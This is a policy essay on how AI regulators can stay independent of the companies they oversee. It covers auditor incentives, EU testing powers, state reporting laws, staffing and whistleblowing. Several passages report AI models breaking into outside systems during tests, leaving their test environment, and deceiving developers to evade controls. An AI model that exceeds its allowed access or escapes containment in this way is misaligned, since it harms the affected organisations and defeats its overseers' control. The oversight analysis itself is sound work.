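Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat are unusually good evidence of what happens when a company chooses its own assessor. Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client.

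Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly selected 233 factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
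- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again, to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors' reports against the engineers' measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference can't be due only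 to better auditors.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a factory from the median to the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters, which were most at risk of regulatory action, made most of the cuts.

The experiment shows that how auditors are hired, paid and checked can determine whether they tell the truth. It can't show how much of the improvement came from any one change, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Assigning auditors at random, for example, might have achieved little if nobody had checked their readings.

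One encouraging difference from Gujarat's auditors is that several AI evaluators refuse the companies' money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it used free access to the company's models. Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. An evaluator funded by donations does not lose a fee when it reports bad news. But the company still chooses the evaluator and can decline to invite it back. Losing access may matter as much as losing a fee to a group whose work and reputation depend on seeing unreleased models.

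Random assignment would also help less with AI than it did in Gujarat. There are only a handful of evaluators and leading developers, so an evaluator that offended a company would probably be assigned to it again soon, and would still need its help.

The engineers in Gujarat could check whether an auditor had lied by putting a probe in the same chimney. There is no equivalent check for AI's most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could prove false. A second evaluator could recount a survey or rerun a hacking test, but if two evaluators disagreed about whether Anthropic's models were misaligned, a regulator would know that the question was open and have no measurement to settle it.

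## Which safeguards preserve independent judgement

When two outside evaluators disagree about a model, a regulator with a legal right to test it, such as the EU AI Office, can check for itself. Such powers make the regulator less dependent on the company for facts and continued cooperation, because the company can't end the relationship, but they don't help officials understand the information they receive.

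### The EU's power to demand answers and models

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. Each request must give a purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. Informal talks therefore continue, but the company knows that the Commission can follow them with a formal demand.

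Under Article 92, the Office can test the model itself to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of national representatives. It can demand source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

The Commission set out the details in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Testers may get the same levels of access as the company's own employees, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the testers' work. Otherwise the company could see which abilities the regulator was worried about and train its next model to pass the same tests. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off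 the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence that the company broke the Act.

The AI Office's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), the requests went to more than 30 developers and asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use.

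A second set of requests allows a rare comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents about this. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Outsiders don't know what was missing, and it may have been minor, but a testing institute in the same position could only have asked for it again.

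By early December the Commission had not announced any compulsory tests or fines. It may also lack power over models still in testing, which are the hardest for outsiders to see. The Act generally exempts testing before release, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The Commission, however, says developers' duties run from the start of a large training run until they retire the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts disagree about how the powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is a product law built around ideas such as "placing on the market".

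A legal duty doesn't guarantee that a company will obey it, either. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

A company could also escape the powers by keeping a model out of Europe. The EU can take this risk more easily than Britain because it is a much larger market.

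### What developers must report in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act make developers report certain facts to the state. Neither law gives officials a general right to test a model, so the laws reduce regulators' dependence on firms only for access to the facts that developers must report.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
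|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | Summaries of the company's assessments, normally every three months | Summaries, through a confidential channel |
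| Whistleblower protection | For some employees | None |

The most demanding duties apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, a threshold that also appears in the New York State Senate's text. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from the determination that an incident has happened, so a slow company investigation can delay the report. The New York office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

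Both laws define incidents narrowly. In New York, a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

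SB 53 was too narrow to cover the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state released what it called next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

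Requiring companies to report costs the state little, but the state needs staff who can evaluate the reports. An emergency services office that receives a company's own summary of its risk assessment may be unable to tell whether the assessment is any good.

### Staff, pay and computing

A regulator with its own experts depends less on AI firms for staff and for help interpreting technical information. Some of the best evidence for employing in-house experts comes from banking, where banks' models understated risk most when their supervisors were overstretched.

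The AI Office has the strongest powers but few people to use them. The unit that received the new powers had 36 staff in July. The Commission then announced another 38 people for the whole Office, according to the Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). In late September, the New York Times put the Office's AI safety unit at only about 40 people, as Uuk notes. Some of the new staff may work in other units or may not have started by then. With requests out to more than 30 developers, the unit has little more than one person for each.

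Eight think tanks have asked for 160 EU enforcement staff by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). By contrast, the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, but they have no legal right to access a model.

Better pay would help with recruitment, and it would cost little compared with the other expenses of testing. Raising the salaries of 50 testers by £100,000 each would cost £5m a year, about 8% of the UK institute's £66m budget. Some of them would still earn less than they could at an AI company. Congress has let American financial regulators pay more than the normal federal scale, and other governments could do the same for AI.

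Computing can be as important as staff, since 200 attempts at a hacking task require about 20 times as much computing as ten. A regulator also needs its own test methods. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing use and test results.

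### Levies and public budgets

Funding for these safeguards can come from the general budget or from a levy on the industry, and both carry risks. Politicians can cut general funding, and companies can lobby them to do so. A levy protects the regulator from such cuts but can make it treat companies as customers.

In New York, large developers will file a disclosure statement and pay a levy to cover a proportionate share of the department's costs of administering this part of the RAISE Act, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

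Levies seem to cause trouble mainly when companies can renegotiate them or leave. Drug companies pay for a large part of the FDA's reviews, and every five years the FDA negotiates the terms with them, including how quickly it will review applications. Von Knebel writes that this arrangement has been associated with faster approvals and with more drugs being withdrawn from the market for safety reasons. The association doesn't show that the fees caused the withdrawals, and faster approval also benefits patients waiting for a drug.

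The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, which could switch regulators by changing their legal status. A Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's budget. Examiners recorded more than 500 serious problems at the bank over five years, but the agency took little formal action before the bank failed in 2008. The fees may not have been the main reason, but they gave the agency a motive to please the bank.

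Only a handful of companies would pay an AI levy, so each would contribute a large share. If five developers each paid $4m and one stopped operating in the state, the regulator would lose a fifth of its $20m. The law could prevent this by setting a fixed total and dividing it among the companies that remain.

### Keeping a record of private talks

Public logs of meetings let outsiders see whom a regulator listens to, which may push it to seek other views, but they don't give it any new facts or skills. For example, the Volcker Rule logs made Krawiec's study possible, but there is no sign that they reduced the banks' advantage in access to regulators.

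The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, advised them in Recommendation 2014-4 not to restrict private contacts before proposing a rule, because officials may get more candid and useful information that way. Agencies could still explain in the proposal how they had used what they heard. The Conference also advised agencies that permit private contacts after the proposal to put written messages and summaries of important conversations in the public file.

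This is a reasonable compromise for most rules, but it is weakest at the early stage, when agencies often settle the main points. The case for logging meetings from the start is stronger for AI because a handful of companies hold so much of the evidence.

After a technical briefing, officials could write down what the company claimed, what evidence it showed, what they checked themselves and what it declined to provide. A log of only names and dates would not show what the company left out. A useful entry might read: "The company described ten tests. It has run fifty and will send the other results by 1 June." An official who took over the file a year later would then know what to ask for. The trouble FDA reviewers had with medium-length summaries suggests that officials should attach the evidence too.

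Regulators can also publish their reasons. According to von Knebel, Peru's telecoms regulator and its energy and mining regulator publish a table with their final decisions that lists who commented, what they asked for and why the regulator accepted or rejected it. A similar table for the EU's code of practice would have made it much easier to judge whether the companies' workshops gave them an unfair advantage. Compiling one takes staff time, though, and officials in a hurry may fill it with stock phrases.

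AI oversight has little transparency at present. The American testing framework is still secret, and the British government won't say which models its testers have received.

### Publishing findings and fixing criteria

A duty to publish findings, or explain why not, mainly makes regulators less dependent on AI firms for continued cooperation. Officials would find it harder to drop a finding quietly to please a company, and could truthfully tell the company that they had no choice.

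The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order anyone to make changes, shows how an agency can work with industry and still judge independently. Manufacturers' engineers help gather the facts, but the Board's staff do the analysis. The Board publishes its recommendations, and the transport secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

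A similar rule for the US centre could have required a public summary of each evaluation within 90 days, or a statement of who had blocked it and on what grounds. The White House could still have halted publication in June, but it would have had to give its reasons for each summary it blocked. Test details that could help attackers would stay secret. The main drawback is that companies might withhold models if they can't stop unfavourable findings from being published. At least one company will accept such terms, since Anthropic has given METR access without keeping a veto over METR's reports.

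Officials also need to decide what would count as failure before a pilot begins, which the FDA did not do in its early Pre-Cert appraisals. Medical research offers some evidence that setting the criteria in advance changes results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Standard treatments also improved over the same period, among other changes, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

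Before an AI pilot starts, officials could write down how many serious failures they would tolerate, who would count them and when the pilot would end. They would lose some flexibility, which matters because the technology may change halfway through, but they could still change the criteria if they did so openly and gave a reason.

### Limits on people who change sides

Staffing rules aim to stop regulators' staff from seeing a risk as their past or future employer sees it. These rules help regulators interpret risks independently, but they can make regulators more dependent on AI firms for staff by shrinking the pool of recruits.

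*Cooling-off periods* restrict what officials can do for industry after they leave. Von Knebel cites evidence that American commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. SEC attorneys enforced the law more toughly once they faced such a rule, which suggests that it can work. But many federal staff gave up pay to avoid it, and it might deter some people from taking the job. A long ban would be especially harmful to an AI testing institute, which needs researchers in their twenties and thirties who expect to change jobs.

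*Recusal* means staying out of work that involves a former employer. American federal staff generally must do this for one year unless their agency gives permission. The SEC's reviewers were most lenient toward clients of their old accounting firms for three to five years, so one year looks too short.

A longer recusal is practical if recruits come from several places. A team with 4 former OpenAI employees among its 12 cyber testers would still have 8 who could test OpenAI's models. If 9 were former OpenAI employees, only 3 would be left, and the institute would have to choose between bias and a shortage of testers.

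*Limits on secondees' tasks* would let an engineer on leave from an AI company train officials or build software, but not write the tests or risk thresholds that apply to her employer. Under a related EU rule, the Commission must consider whether the outside experts it appoints to test models share staff, resources or ownership with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but if the Commission applied the criteria strictly, it might have to turn away some of the most experienced evaluators, who learned their trade by working with the companies.

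*Rotation* moves inspectors before they become too close to one company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and normally limits a posting at one plant to seven years. That gives inspectors time to learn a complicated plant well, but perhaps also to make friends there. The limit does not guarantee vigilance. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid, although the Commission had inspectors on site.

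A seven-year rotation period would be far too long in AI, where a tester might examine dozens of models from one company in that time. Testers could instead move to a different company's models every year or two, while one colleague stays to pass on what the team has learned. But there are so few leading developers that testers would soon return to the same ones, so rotation is probably less useful than recusal.

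### Paying other people to disagree

Academics, public-interest groups and rival companies can make a regulator less dependent on an AI firm for both facts and interpretation, if they can afford to take part. Wei and colleagues recommend involving them early in policymaking, funding them from outside industry, and giving academics computing power and data.

Von Knebel notes that the Canada Energy Regulator pays individuals and non-profit groups outside the industry to study a project's likely effects and appear at public hearings. An AI regulator could similarly fund a group that wanted to rerun a company's bias tests, for example. The regulator would have to choose whom to fund, and might favour groups that already agreed with it.

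The European Commission appointed the members of the EU's scientific panel in June 2026 in a personal capacity, and they have already supplied questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to account for every containment breach by a model, including any that had not made the news. A regulator that relied on company briefings might not have known to ask for that.

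Panels can also leave the people they are supposed to include with little influence. Von Knebel describes an earlier EU expert group on AI that had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The group removed "red lines" against uses such as autonomous weapons in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

Rival developers have the skills and computing power that most charities lack. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Competitors have a reason to find faults in each other's models, but they may keep quiet about faults they share, much as the hedge funds in Krawiec's study did not argue for a strict rule against the banks.

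### Would companies say less?

The strongest objection to many of these safeguards is that they could destroy the candour that makes dialogue useful. An engineer who would admit over coffee that a test is unreliable may say nothing if a lawyer has to approve a written summary. Fines for misleading answers could make this worse, because short answers are often the safest.

Nobody has measured this effect for AI regulators, but American companies faced a similar change in 2000, when the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure barred them from giving important news to favoured investors and analysts before telling the public. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003) found no clear loss of information before earnings announcements, and companies published more forecasts, although opponents of the rule had warned that they would say less.

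Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007) reported less reassuring results. Small companies lost 17% of the analysts who had followed them and had to pay more to raise money. Companies with complex information to explain suffered most. AI companies have very complex information to explain, so they would probably be somewhat less candid if they had to hold every technical conversation in public.

A regulator can make disclosure formal without making it public. The EU can demand a document and keep any trade secrets in it confidential. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York will take companies' assessments of internal models through a confidential channel, and only authorised staff may see them. A regulator could also tell the public that a meeting took place and what it was about, but keep the details in its files. Confidentiality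 removes much of a company's reason to stay silent, but it doesn't remove the fear that the regulator will use the information against the company.

Protected reporting can give regulators some of the information that companies withhold, because employees may talk when their company won't. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers report near misses, promised them confidentiality and stopped punishing them for what they reported. Nørbjerg (2003) found that they filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Some of the increase must have come from previously unreported minor events, but these often reveal faults before anyone is killed. The Danish system combined protection with a duty to report, so it doesn't show that protection alone would have been enough.

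AI workers have less protection than Danish controllers. The AI Office runs a confidential tool for whistleblowers, but European law may not help an engineer whose employer dismisses her in San Francisco. Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed its whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York dropped both whistleblower protection and outside audits from its final law. Confidentiality also has limits in a small team. If only six people knew that someone had switched off a monitoring system, the company could probably guess who reported it.

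The table gives a rough judgement of how far each safeguard could reduce each kind of dependence in AI oversight:

| Safeguard | Access to facts | Interpretation | People and money | Continued cooperation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand information and test models | A lot | No effect | No effect | A lot | Promising, but only four months of use |
| Incident-reporting duties | Some | No effect | No effect | Some | Weak so far, because definitions are narrow |
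| Own staff, computing and tests | A little | A lot | A lot | A little | Good, mostly from banking |
| Levy with a total fixed by law | No effect | No effect | A lot | No effect | Mixed |
| Meeting logs and written summaries | A little | Some | No effect | No effect | Weak |
| Duty to publish or explain | No effect | No effect | No effect | Some | Limited, from crash investigations |
| Criteria fixed before a pilot | No effect | Some | No effect | No effect | Fairly good in medicine |
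| Cooling-off periods | No effect | Some | Can make it worse | No effect | Mixed |
| Recusal and limits on secondees | No effect | Some | Can make it worse | No effect | Fairly good on the bias, weak on the remedy |
| Rotation | No effect | A little, but loses knowledge | No effect | A little | Weak |
| Funding for outside critics | Some | Some | Some | A little | Limited |
| Protected reporting channels | Some | Some | No effect | Some | Good in aviation |
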